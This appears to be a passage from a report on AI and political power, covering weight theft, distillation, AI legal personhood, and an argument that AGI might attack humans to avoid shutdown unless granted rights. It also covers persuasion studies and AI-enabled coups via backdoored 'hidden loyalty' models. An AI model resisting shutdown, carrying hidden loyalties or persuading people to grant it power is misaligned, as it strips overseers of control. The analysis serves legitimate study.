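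Large model files are somewhat easier to protect because they take longer to copy. A model with a trillion weights, each taking up one byte, would fill a one-terabyte file. A thief could copy it in under three hours at 100 megabytes per second, but would need about 12 days if the developer limited all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second. The limit would give guards more time to notice the theft, but it would not stop someone from carrying the file out on a disk. OpenAI tightened access to its weights after the Hugging Face attack.

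Rivals can also copy much of what a model does without stealing its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026) calls distillation a major reason why Chinese models have almost caught up with American ones. He cites a leaderboard on which the gap fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. But he doesn't separate distillation from other causes, such as China's own research, and a small gap on one leaderboard doesn't show that the gap is small in hacking or military planning.

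Elbaum also makes distillation look cheaper than it is. He compares a $600 project at Stanford University in 2023 with the $82,000 cost of training Llama. But the Stanford team started from a finished Llama model and used answers from an OpenAI model to teach it to follow instructions, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. Unlike someone who steals a model's weights, someone distilling the model can copy only what appears in its answers, and the company that runs it can withhold dangerous skills or block accounts that send suspiciously many questions.

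Distillation still shortens a lead. Suppose a rival would need *L* months to catch up through its own research, or *d* months to copy a model after its release. If the leader keeps the model private for *h* months first, then

lead = the smaller of *L* and *h* + *d*

If distillation takes four months, a leader that is 12 months ahead keeps only a four-month lead if it releases its model immediately, and a seven-month lead if it waits three months. Elbaum proposes delaying the public release of important new models while the Pentagon has exclusive use of them. The delay would also make hospitals and power companies wait for tools that could find flaws in their own systems.

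The extra months would help less than faster repairs. A government that fixes half of its remaining flaws every three months would fix about 60% of its flaws in four months, while one that takes a year to fix half would fix only a third in seven months.

Copying is therefore a serious threat to a leader that relies on having the best model, but a less serious one if the leader has already used its model to repair its systems. The leader may also have more computer chips, and a rival would need many of them to run thousands of copies. A stolen model also falls behind quickly. If the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, after a year the leader's newest model would handle tasks about six times as long as the stolen one could. To keep up, the thief would have to steal again or use the stolen model to speed up its own research.

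## Could AI systems become citizens or hold public office?

An AI system could perhaps already control a company and use it to own property and sign contracts. The law would have to change before an AI system could become a citizen, vote or hold public office, and no country is known to have allowed one to do any of these things, except symbolically. Analysts disagree about whether legal rights for AI would make people safer or help AI systems take power from them.

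### Five kinds of status

Each of the five kinds of status in the table can exist without some of the others. This is easy to forget because most adults have the first four, at least in their own country, and a few also hold public office.

| Status | What it involves | An example of its separateness |
|---|---|---|
| Moral status | How the holder is treated matters for the holder's own sake | A mouse has it but cannot own anything |
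| Legal personhood | The capacity to hold rights and duties in law | A company has it but feels nothing |
| Citizenship | Membership of a political community | A baby has it but cannot vote |
| The vote | A say in who governs | New Zealand gives it to permanent residents who are not citizens |
| Public office | Authority to decide on behalf of the state | Mark Carney ran the Bank of England before he became a British citizen |

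Legal personhood would be the most useful first step for an AI system seeking power, because it could then own money and use it to hire people and rent computers. In the United States, companies may spend unlimited amounts on election campaigns as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates, so an AI system that controlled a company could influence voters even if it couldn't vote. An AI system could also exercise the power of an office without holding it, if a minister signed whatever it proposed.

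According to *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* (2024), personhood is a flexible and political concept that has changed throughout American history. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) go further in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treating personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can split up to solve particular problems. For instance, a state could make an AI system liable for damage and let it hold money to pay compensation, but give it no other rights.

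Others think rights should depend on what AI systems are. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Who Has Rights?*, argues that an AI system without emotions has no moral rights and should have no legal ones. Companies have legal rights but no emotions, so his argument needs a further reason to treat them differently from AI systems, perhaps that companies' rights ultimately serve people. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, reject the question because they think machines are not the kind of thing that can be granted or denied rights.

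The dispute has begun to affect products. In autumn 2026 Anthropic, which thinks some AI tools might be conscious, said it would soon forbid users from abusing Claude. Prensa Libre's *Por qué creer que la IA tiene conciencia y sentimientos*, a BBC report in Spanish, also quotes Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft AI, who fears models will become harder to control if developers tell them to think they have feelings and rights.

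### The company with nobody in it

In the mid-2010s Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described how an AI system might get the practical benefits of legal personhood without any new law. Someone sets up a limited liability company, a type of American company whose owners, called members, largely write its rules. The founder writes a rule that the company must do whatever a particular AI system decides, gives the company some money and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property, sign contracts and sue, but nobody has the authority to overrule the AI system. If the company also owned the computers and software that the system ran on, the system would in effect own itself.

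Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, argued in "Algorithmic Entities" (2018) that such companies would be hard to prevent. States and countries compete to register companies, and a company registered in one place can usually do business in others, so a single permissive government might be enough to let them operate widely. He worried particularly about criminals using them, since a court cannot imprison a company with no people in it.

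Critics doubt that the method works. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days. Bayern thinks a carefully written agreement could avoid this, and another version of the method has two companies own each other. Judges might still refuse to let a founder use rules meant for human owners in this way. There could also be practical obstacles, since banks usually want to know which people control an account. If the AI system ran on a model rented from a developer, the developer could cut it off regardless of the company's rules.

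A second objection is that people would use AI systems to avoid being held accountable. Jacobin's *Giving Rights to Robots Is a Bad Idea* (2026) argues that the rich have long used corporate personhood this way, and that robot personhood would give them another means of doing so. Andrzej Porębski, a Polish researcher quoted by Prensa Libre, expects companies to say "it's not us, it's the AI". A landlord could, for example, put his worst building into a company that is run by an AI system and has almost no money. Tenants who won a case against the company would collect little or nothing, while the landlord kept the rent he had already taken out. Courts can sometimes make the people behind a company pay, but only if those people can be identified.

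Company law could also lead to fuller rights for AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, Ehrett (2026) opposes this but thinks it could happen, because judges reason by analogy and American courts have already given companies rights such as freedom of speech.

### Robots, candidates and a minister

In October 2017 Saudi Arabia announced at an investment conference in Riyadh that it had made Sophia, a humanoid robot built by Hanson Robotics, a citizen. The announcement is best understood as publicity. It never became clear what rights or duties the citizenship involved, Sophia remained a company's product, and Saudi Arabia holds no national elections for any citizen to vote in.

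In February 2017 the European Parliament made a more serious but much narrower proposal, about liability. It asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" in the long run, so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. The resolution did not bind the Commission, which never proposed such a law. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter in 2018, partly because they feared manufacturers might escape responsibility. In 2020 Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

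The "AI candidates" of recent elections have been people who promised to follow a machine. In Britain's 2024 general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as the human behind "AI Steve" and won 179 votes. In the same year Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, promising to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions, and lost heavily. If he had won, he would legally have been the mayor and could have ignored VIC. OpenAI, whose technology VIC used, said it had taken action against the bot for breaking its rules on political campaigning. A town whose mayor relied on such a chatbot would have given a private company some control over its government.

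Albania has gone furthest, at least in name. Its prime minister, Edi Rama, made a chatbot called Diella minister of state for artificial intelligence. Diella had previously helped people use a government website. Parliament approved Rama's government on 18 September 2025, after watching a video in which an avatar in traditional dress promised decisions free of corruption. Diella was supposed to take part in public procurement, in which the state chooses its suppliers.

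A year later, Diella had no ministry building, staff or budget, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The director of the procurement agency said the project was still in development, and its managers had only just finished the technical specifications. The government had never named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition took that question to the Constitutional Court. 24 Orë's *Më pak burokraci*, an Albanian news report, still calls Diella a virtual minister, but it describes a video message presenting a new procurement scheme.

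Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the agency that built and runs Diella. They suspect that its officials rigged contracts worth tens of millions of euros in return for bribes, and its director is under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to do this. But the case illustrates a weakness in the idea of an incorruptible machine minister. If Diella did choose suppliers, whoever wrote its instructions and ran its servers could favour a particular company, so anyone offering a bribe would approach the agency instead of the procurement officials.

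### The argument that rights would make people safer

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), a law review article, argues that people should protect themselves by giving AGI certain rights. Most other arguments for AI rights concern what people might owe to AI systems. This one depends only on how AI systems behave, so it applies even if they have no feelings.

Salib and Goldstein start from current law, under which an AGI would be its developer's property. If the AGI were misaligned, its owner would want to switch it off or retrain it, because it would be spending valuable computing time on the wrong goal, and police and courts would take the owner's side. The AGI would therefore have a reason to disable people first. They describe this as a game in which each side either ignores the other or attacks, meaning it tries to end the other's ability to pursue its goals. The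 AI's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each. Threatening to punish the AGI would not help, because it already expects to be switched off.

A right not to be deleted might help, but only under lucky conditions. Salib and Goldstein suppose that people keep an AGI working for them but treat it better than they otherwise would, which shifts to the AGI 1,500 of the 5,000 that people would gain from a successful attack. The AGI would then get more by obeying than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people would keep 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But if a successful attack were worth only 3,999, no split would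 satisfy both, because the AGI would still need at least 1,000 to obey and people would need at least 3,000 to prefer this arrangement. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since every improvement in the AGI's treatment reduces their own share.

Both sides gain from trade, so Salib and Goldstein would let AGI make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it or its property. An AGI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goal. Courts could enforce millions of small bargains like this, but not a contract between humans and AGI not to destroy each other, because no court would survive to enforce it. In their model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side. An attack brings the attacker 5,000 units once and ends all trade, so peace is worth more after 1,667 trades (5,000 ÷ 3, rounded up).

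This result requires patience. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. That is true only for a very patient trader. If each trade counts for δ times as much as the one before, an endless series is worth

3/(1 − δ)

which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. An AGI that traded once a day would have to value next year at more than about 80% of this year. Below that level, no number of trades would be enough. A small risk that trade will end has the same effect as impatience, so even a fully patient AGI would prefer to attack if it saw more than a 0.06% chance, at each trade, that the next one would never happen. The exact numbers mean little, since Salib and Goldstein chose them only as an illustration, and many trades could take place at once. But the model makes peace depend on a long future, and the future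 of relations between people and AGI would be very uncertain.

### When trade stops paying

The argument fails if people have nothing that AGI needs, because an attack would then always be worth more to it than trade. If each trade were worth 0.3 to the AGI instead of 3, it would take 16,667 trades to match the value of an attack.

Salib and Goldstein think this could take longer than people expect, because of comparative advantage. They give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She still hires an accountant for $300, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AGI that was better than people at everything might still hire them for jobs that would take it away from more valuable work.

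Whether it would do so depends on what the AGI is short of. Suppose it could repair a server by steering a robot, which would use ten hours of a chip's time and 5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. A human mechanic would use no chip time but would need 50 kilowatt-hours for food, heating and travel. An AGI short of chips would hire the mechanic. An AGI short of electricity would do the job itself, and might also want the electricity that keeps the mechanic alive. Salib and Goldstein accept that such an AI would have a strong incentive to "let humans starve in the dark". Data centres already use a great deal of electricity, so such a shortage is not a remote possibility.

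The model also doesn't apply if the AGI is so strong that it would lose almost nothing by attacking. Otherwise, both sides have a reason to bargain, because a war would destroy some of what they were fighting over. In one example, a war destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, so each can expect an average of 40% of the original resources from fighting. Any peaceful split that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both.

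By the same arithmetic, peace could be much worse for people. If the AGI had a 90% chance of winning, it could expect 72% from a war and people could expect 8%. Both would prefer peace as long as people got between 8% and 28%. Contracts might prevent violence in this case, but people would still have lost most of their power.

Rights could even help bring this about, since an AGI could spend its earnings on weapons, political influence or more computing power. Salib and Goldstein reply that moderately powerful AGI would attack anyway if it had no rights, so at worst rights would postpone the conflict. They also want to make the rights conditional on duties, such as not using wealth to become more dangerous. But they assume that the original game describes the situation correctly. If people could reliably switch off a misaligned system, they would not need to buy its cooperation, and giving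 it property might create a new danger. Even with trading rights, mutual attack remains possible, because a side that expects an attack does best to attack as well.

Salib and Goldstein do not extend the argument to every right. They would deny AI systems a right to improve themselves, a general right to privacy and a right to reproduce. They take no firm position on the right to vote. Foreign companies and immigrants often have secure property rights without it, but AI systems that could not vote might fear that a future government would tax away everything they owned.

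### What would count as one voter?

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who wrote *Keep the Future Human*, take the other side in *The Rights Monster* (November 2026). Their title recalls the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a creature that enjoys everything so much that a society trying to maximise total happiness would have to give it everything. A system that can be copied creates a similar problem for a society that gives everyone equal rights, because each new copy has a claim equal to a person's.

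Suppose a country with ten million human voters also gives a vote to each copy of an AI system. If the people split 5.5 million to 4.5 million, 1,000,001 copies voting for the losing side would reverse the result. If it cost $1 to run each copy for the hour it took to vote, this would cost about $1 million. People can also add voters who may agree with them by having children, but that takes about 18 years and the children often disagree with their parents.

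The country would therefore have to decide what counted as one voter, and the obvious answers all have problems.

| One vote for each | Votes for ten million copies | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | 10 million | Whoever owns the most chips can win |
| Trained model | 1 | A developer can make thousands of slightly different models |
| Group of copies with the same goals | 1, if they all agree | Nobody can reliably check a system's goals |
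| Identity registered by the state | As many as the state allows | Whoever controls registration can decide elections |

Salib and Goldstein suggest that copies that have identical goals and can coordinate are best described as a single decision-maker, which supports something like the third answer. But copies don't always act alike, as the agent that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face showed. Two copies that had spent a year working for different employers might disagree about a lot. If copies could get separate votes by disagreeing, they would have a reason to fake disagreement.

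A state could instead give all AI systems together a fixed share of the vote, such as 5%. Copying a system would then not reduce people's share of the vote, though developers might still compete to fill the AI share with their own systems. In the City of London, companies appoint human voters for local elections, and the number depends on the size of their workforce. A similar rule for AI would need a limit that nobody could raise by adding computers.

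In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers several ways to treat systems that might or might not be persons. One is to give them "credence-weighted" rights, which depend on how likely a system is to be a person. Weighting votes this way wouldn't stop an owner from gaining votes by copying a system. If each copy had a 1% chance of being a person and therefore got a hundredth of a vote, ten million copies would have 100,000 votes, and a billion copies would have ten million.

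Copying an AI system is less of a problem for public office, because a town has only one mayor no matter how many copies seek the job. But a thousand towns might choose the same model. Its developer could then change policy in all of them overnight by changing the model, and a hidden flaw would affect every town at once.

### Rights with an off-switch

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has warned that if AI systems get rights, people will not be allowed to shut them down. Alexander and Simon reply, in *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose Between AI Rights and Human Safety* (2026), that human rights law has always balanced one person's rights against another's. A government can quarantine someone with a dangerous infection, for example, although the patient has a right to liberty and has done nothing wrong. As the title of another of their pieces, "AI Rights with an Off-Switch",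 suggests, AI systems could have rights while people kept the power to turn them off.

Shutdown is also less final for software than death is for a person. A law could let people stop a dangerous system immediately but require them to keep a copy, which they could restart if a court later found the shutdown unjustified. The hearing would have to come after the shutdown, because an off switch would not serve its purpose if the system's lawyers could delay its use for a month.

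An off-switch also weakens Salib and Goldstein's argument. If an AGI faced a 1% chance of permanent shutdown at each trade, it could expect about 100 trades, worth 300 in total, so an attack worth 5,000 would be much more attractive. Preserving a copy of the AGI and its property during a shutdown would reduce this effect, since trade could resume later. Even so, people's ability to stop the system at any time would protect them more than its profits from peace would.

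Some protections for AI systems would not give them power. The forum post *AI welfare vs. AI rights* distinguishes protecting AI systems from harm, as the law protects children, from giving them legal autonomy. A rule against tormenting a chatbot would not give it money or a vote. If chatbots turned out to feel nothing, people would have lost little by following the rule.

### Bans and public opinion

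Several American states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, in a law that also covers animals, objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a person. These laws were partly a response to campaigns to give rivers and forests legal rights. They might not stop Bayern's method, because the legal person in that method is the company, not the AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 was meant to close that gap. It would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property, managing companies or marrying.

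Such bans are arguably premature. Nobody knows whether future AI systems will be able to suffer, and a legislature cannot settle that by declaring them nonsentient. A broad ban could also rule out useful forms of limited personhood, such as one that requires an AI system to carry insurance and pay for the damage it does. If Salib and Goldstein are right, a ban might also remove a way to avoid conflict between humans and AI.

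A legislature can repeal a ban on AI rights fairly easily, but it may struggle to take rights back from a system that has used them to become rich. The right to vote would be the hardest to withdraw, since AI voters could help defeat any attempt. This is a stronger argument for barring AI systems from voting and holding office than for denying them every form of legal personhood.

The public mostly opposes AI rights. In a June 2026 survey, 77% of respondents wanted AI always to be treated as a tool. But answers may depend on what kind of AI people are asked to imagine. When the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked about *sentient* AI in 2023, 38% of American adults supported giving it legal rights, although 69% wanted to ban its development. About one in five thought some AI systems were already sentient.

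AI systems could also deliberately change public opinion. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, another forum post, predicts that AI agents with their own goals may try to persuade people to let them own property and bring legal claims. A commenter on *The stakes of AI moral status* worries that very persuasive systems will convince people that the systems deserve moral concern, whether or not they do. Voters and legislators would give such a system the rights it asked for, so it could gain power without breaking into anything.

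## What power do citizens keep if the state no longer needs them?

Citizens would still have votes, courts and legal rights, but a government would lose less by ignoring them. Rulers have often granted rights to people whose taxes, work or military service they needed. If AI systems did most of the work and also enforced the law, citizens' power would depend on existing institutions and on whether the people and machines that carry out orders still obeyed those institutions.

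### Rights in return for service

Charles I of England ruled without Parliament for 11 years, then recalled it in 1640 because he needed taxes to fight the Scots. Workers have had similar leverage. In April 1893 Belgian workers held a general strike, and within days parliament agreed to give all adult men the vote, though richer and better-educated men got extra votes.

Soldiers could bargain too, because an army fights badly if its men don't care who wins. In *War and Endogenous Democracy*, Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) explain why a rich elite might share power with the men it conscripts. A conscript risks his life during the war, but his reward, such as benefits paid for by taxing the rich, comes afterward, when the elite has less reason to keep its promise. The vote solves this problem because voters can tax the rich themselves, but during the war the vote is also only a promise. In the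 model, the elite keeps that promise because another war is likely to follow soon, and soldiers who felt cheated wouldn't fight hard in it.

The theory predicts that elites concede the vote when the danger from abroad is moderate. If the danger is small, the elite would lose less from defeat in war than from sharing power. If it is very large, the elite will keep needing its soldiers, so the soldiers can trust its promises of money and the elite can keep the vote to itself. Ticchi and Vindigni think their theory can explain why Prussia, and later Germany, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy.

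The dates fit the theory fairly well. On their list, universal suffrage came to Austria in 1918, Germany in 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. But the list also includes Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands, which all stayed neutral in the First World War. Neutral countries had conscripts and feared invasion, so these cases don't refute the theory. However, fear of revolution might explain some of the same dates.

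Other cases fit this pattern less well. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, in peacetime. Black Americans fought in both world wars, yet southern states kept most of them from voting until the 1960s. The Soviet Union conscripted tens of millions of people in the Second World War but held no free elections afterwards. Zwittlinger argues in *Democracy in the Trenches* that war harms democracy because people develop democratic norms only when they can take their safety for granted.

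Governments can also make people willing to fight without giving them power. Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017) quotes a summary of research by the economists Alesina, Reich and Riboni. They argue that elites won support for mass armies by providing public services and taking less for themselves, but also by making the population more alike through nation-building. A state that can shape what its people want may not have to offer them as much.

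### What happened when armies shrank

The era of mass armies was fairly short. *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) uses data on the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army of millions would have starved, because soldiers had to live off the land they marched through. Railways let states feed and move armies that made up a tenth of their population. In wartime, each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops. Precise long-range weapons later made huge armies less useful, and after great powers acquired cruise missiles, they mobilised over one percentage point less of their population. Onorato and colleagues are more cautious about the missile result, because these states were also developing nuclear and other weapons.

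The study explains the size of armies, but not who could vote. It finds that democracies mobilised about 1.3 percentage points more of their population than other great powers, which is consistent with a bargain between rulers and soldiers. But it can't establish whether democracy or higher mobilisation came first.

The United States ended conscription in 1973 and France phased it out around 2000, but neither took the vote away from the people it no longer called up. Many other countries became democracies in the same period. This suggests that the vote did not depend mainly on military service. Rights can outlast the need that helped to create them, which is the best historical reason to doubt that AI would end them. However, these states still needed their citizens as workers and taxpayers, and AGI could remove those needs, along with the need for soldiers, within a few decades.

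### When is it worth conceding?

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson emphasise rulers' fear of revolution rather than their need for soldiers. In a simplified version of the argument, rulers lose 100 if a revolt succeeds and nothing if it fails. They can prevent the revolt by conceding political rights, but then they lose 20.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds | Expected loss if rulers refuse | Loss if they concede | Better choice for rulers |
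|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40 | 20 | Concede |
| 20% | 20 | 20 | Either |
| 10% | 10 | 20 | Refuse |

Suppose the chance is 40% at first, so the rulers concede. If cameras then identify protest organisers and drones clear the streets, the chance might fall to 10%, and rulers who had not yet conceded would refuse. The same arithmetic applies to rights that people already have. If the rulers would gain 20 by taking them back, with a 10% chance of losing 100, they would come out 10 ahead on average.

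Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why people might demand the vote instead of accepting money. Suppose citizens can threaten their rulers only one year in five, and the rulers pay them 10 in those years and nothing in the others. The payments average 2 a year. Citizens who want at least 6 a year have a reason to revolt while they can, unless they get the vote and can use it to keep the payments going in quiet years. With better surveillance, citizens could threaten their rulers less often, so promises of money would be worth even less.

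The model leaves out a lot, including concessions smaller than full political rights. At a 10% risk of revolt, rulers would still do better to make any concession that ended the threat and lost them less than 10. Citizens might therefore get less than full rights without losing everything. Some rulers would also see a revolt as a greater loss than in the model, since it might kill them. If they valued that loss at 300, they would grant full rights even at a 10% risk.

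The model also treats the rulers as one person. In a democracy, politicians compete for votes, and a president who wants to cancel an election has rivals who would gain by stopping him. The model leaves out moral limits and the economic cost of repression. That cost is high when a government needs people to work, but AI could reduce it.

### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose their influence even if no ruler set out to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because these systems have always needed people.

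In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, so businesses mostly pay people to make things for other people. If AI took over most jobs, people would have less to spend, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster competitors. Expecting automation could also speed it up. Students who expect AI to replace accountants won't train as accountants, so firms may run short of them and automate sooner.

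Ideas have always spread through people, which limited the harm they could do, since an ideology that destroyed its followers usually disappeared with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. They could also test millions of messages to find the ones people can't resist, faster than a society could learn to recognise the manipulation. People who got their news, advice and companionship from AI would have less influence over one another.

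**The state.** Kulveit and colleagues examine three ways in which governments depend on people:

- *Taxes.* Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from its citizens' work and spending. A crackdown that made them work and spend 10% less would cost it 8% of its revenue. If AI companies paid 90% of all taxes, the same crackdown would cost it only 1%.
- *Security.* Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government can't treat their families too badly. Machines have no families, and they could also help the government to predict protests and stop them early.
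- *Law.* If AI systems drafted and interpreted most laws, the rules might become too complex for people to follow without an AI system to explain them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that these systems may not keep each other in check, because influence can work in either direction. The state can regulate the economy and voters can regulate the state, but companies can also use their wealth to shape policy and public attitudes, as tobacco companies did for decades. A remedy in one system can also put more strain on another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, it would solve much of the economic problem, but citizens would then rely for money on a state that no longer depended on them.

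In the milder outcome, people live well but have little say in what happens. In the worst outcome, they can't afford land, energy or food because AI systems can use those resources more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting what AI may own or decide, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of influence, and that a country that limits AI on its own may fall behind others that don't.

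### The intelligence curse

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), but they focus more on the people in charge. They compare AGI to oil. A government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to educate its people or listen to them, because its income doesn't depend on their productivity. Drago and Laine expect AGI to have the same effect on governments and companies, so that powerful people would stop investing in everyone else. They want AI tools that make individuals more productive instead of replacing them, and stronger democratic institutions before the change comes.

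The evidence from oil is mixed. Michael Ross, a political scientist, found in 2001 that countries with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive a large source of income that needs few workers. But most Norwegians still work and pay taxes, so their government has always depended on them more than one funded by AGI might.

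### Could voters and courts keep control?

A government might keep serving people it doesn't need if they could still vote it out. Retired people do little paid work and no military service, but politicians in most democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. AI could also strengthen voters' control. A human official who dislikes a new law can delay it or apply it badly, while a reliable AI system would carry out what parliament had decided. Courts could use AI to check thousands of government decisions that no judge has time to read.

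The comparison with pensioners has a weakness, though, because pensioners live among workers who expect to retire one day and want pensions too. If hardly anyone worked, no such group would protect voters from a government that wanted to ignore them.

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less, because politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. People might also need other AI systems to check the answers. This reliance would seriously weaken citizens' control if the systems were misaligned or served somebody else, but much less so if they gave honest advice and voters could replace the politicians who took it.

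People could also keep some power by owning shares in AI companies. But Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners were rich and powerful when the industrial revolution began and still lost ground to entrepreneurs. In addition, ownership protects people only while courts enforce it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the mechanisms in these scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Slower or interrupted progress would give voters time to react. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that one protection would weaken, but they don't show that votes and courts would fail without it. Whether they would depends partly on whether voters can still make up their own minds and whether anyone would enforce their decisions.

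### How well AI persuades

The best evidence on AI and voters' opinions comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), a preprint first released in June 2026. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

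| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but it still beat them by 4.1 points.

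The AI's advantage came largely from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the coached debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the AI had to write short messages at human speed, its lead over the debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were poor at noticing which persuaders made false claims.

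The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting people give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. If a campaign got a tenth of all voters to have one such conversation, the average opinion across the electorate would move by about 1.3 points that day and only 0.2 points months later. These shifts are small, but they could matter in a close election, particularly if the conversations took place just before it.

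The experiments also favoured AI in some ways. The human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while they waited for a reply, and all the conversations were in writing between strangers. Participants were paid, whereas most voters would not spend 14 minutes discussing policy with a campaign's chatbot. But people who already talk to a chatbot every day might hear its arguments hundreds of times, and nobody has tested whether the effects would then add up. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

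### Coups that need few people

Votes matter little if a leader can ignore them. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers and police officers carried out their orders half-heartedly, protesters obstructed them, and enough lawmakers reached the chamber to vote the decree down within hours.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power without the cooperation of many people. If a coup needs ten military units and each has an independent 80% chance of obeying, the chance that all ten obey is only about 11%. If the same AI model ran all ten, they would probably all obey or all refuse, so the coup's success would depend largely on how that model was trained.

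The model might also have a hidden loyalty. A company's chief executive, or an employee with enough access, could train it to secretly serve them while behaving normally in tests. If the company then used that model to help build the next one, the loyalty could carry over, and the armed forces might buy the new model without knowing. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that something similar is possible by training models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

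Exclusive access to the best systems is another danger. A few people who controlled an AI system far ahead of all others could use thousands of copies of it to plan a coup, hack opponents or design weapons, and everyone who might stop them would have weaker tools. Elbaum's proposal to give the Pentagon exclusive use of new models for some months would protect a military lead, but it would also increase this risk.

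Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose safeguards against all three dangers, and each has a weak point.

| Danger | Safeguard | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| AI forces that obey any order | Train them to refuse illegal orders, and don't let one person control them all | People may disagree about what is legal in a crisis |
| Hidden loyalties | Let independent experts inspect models, and protect training from tampering | Inspectors may miss a well-hidden loyalty |
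| Exclusive access | Share the best systems among several institutions, and disclose what they can do | Wider access makes theft and misuse easier |

Training AI forces to refuse illegal orders would restore some of the protection that reluctant soldiers provide. A drone that refuses by staying on the ground is much less dangerous than one that attacks the person who gave the order, so this training may be compatible with keeping AI under human control. It is harder to decide whose view of the law the drone should follow. If a president and a supreme court each claimed to be acting legally, whoever had written the drone's instructions might end up deciding between them.

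A government would also have to accept machines that could refuse its orders, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests it might not want to. Legislatures have the best chance of imposing rules that require such machines before armies and police forces automate, when a leader who wanted to break those rules would still need many people's help.

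## Should states race to AGI, deter one another or hold back?

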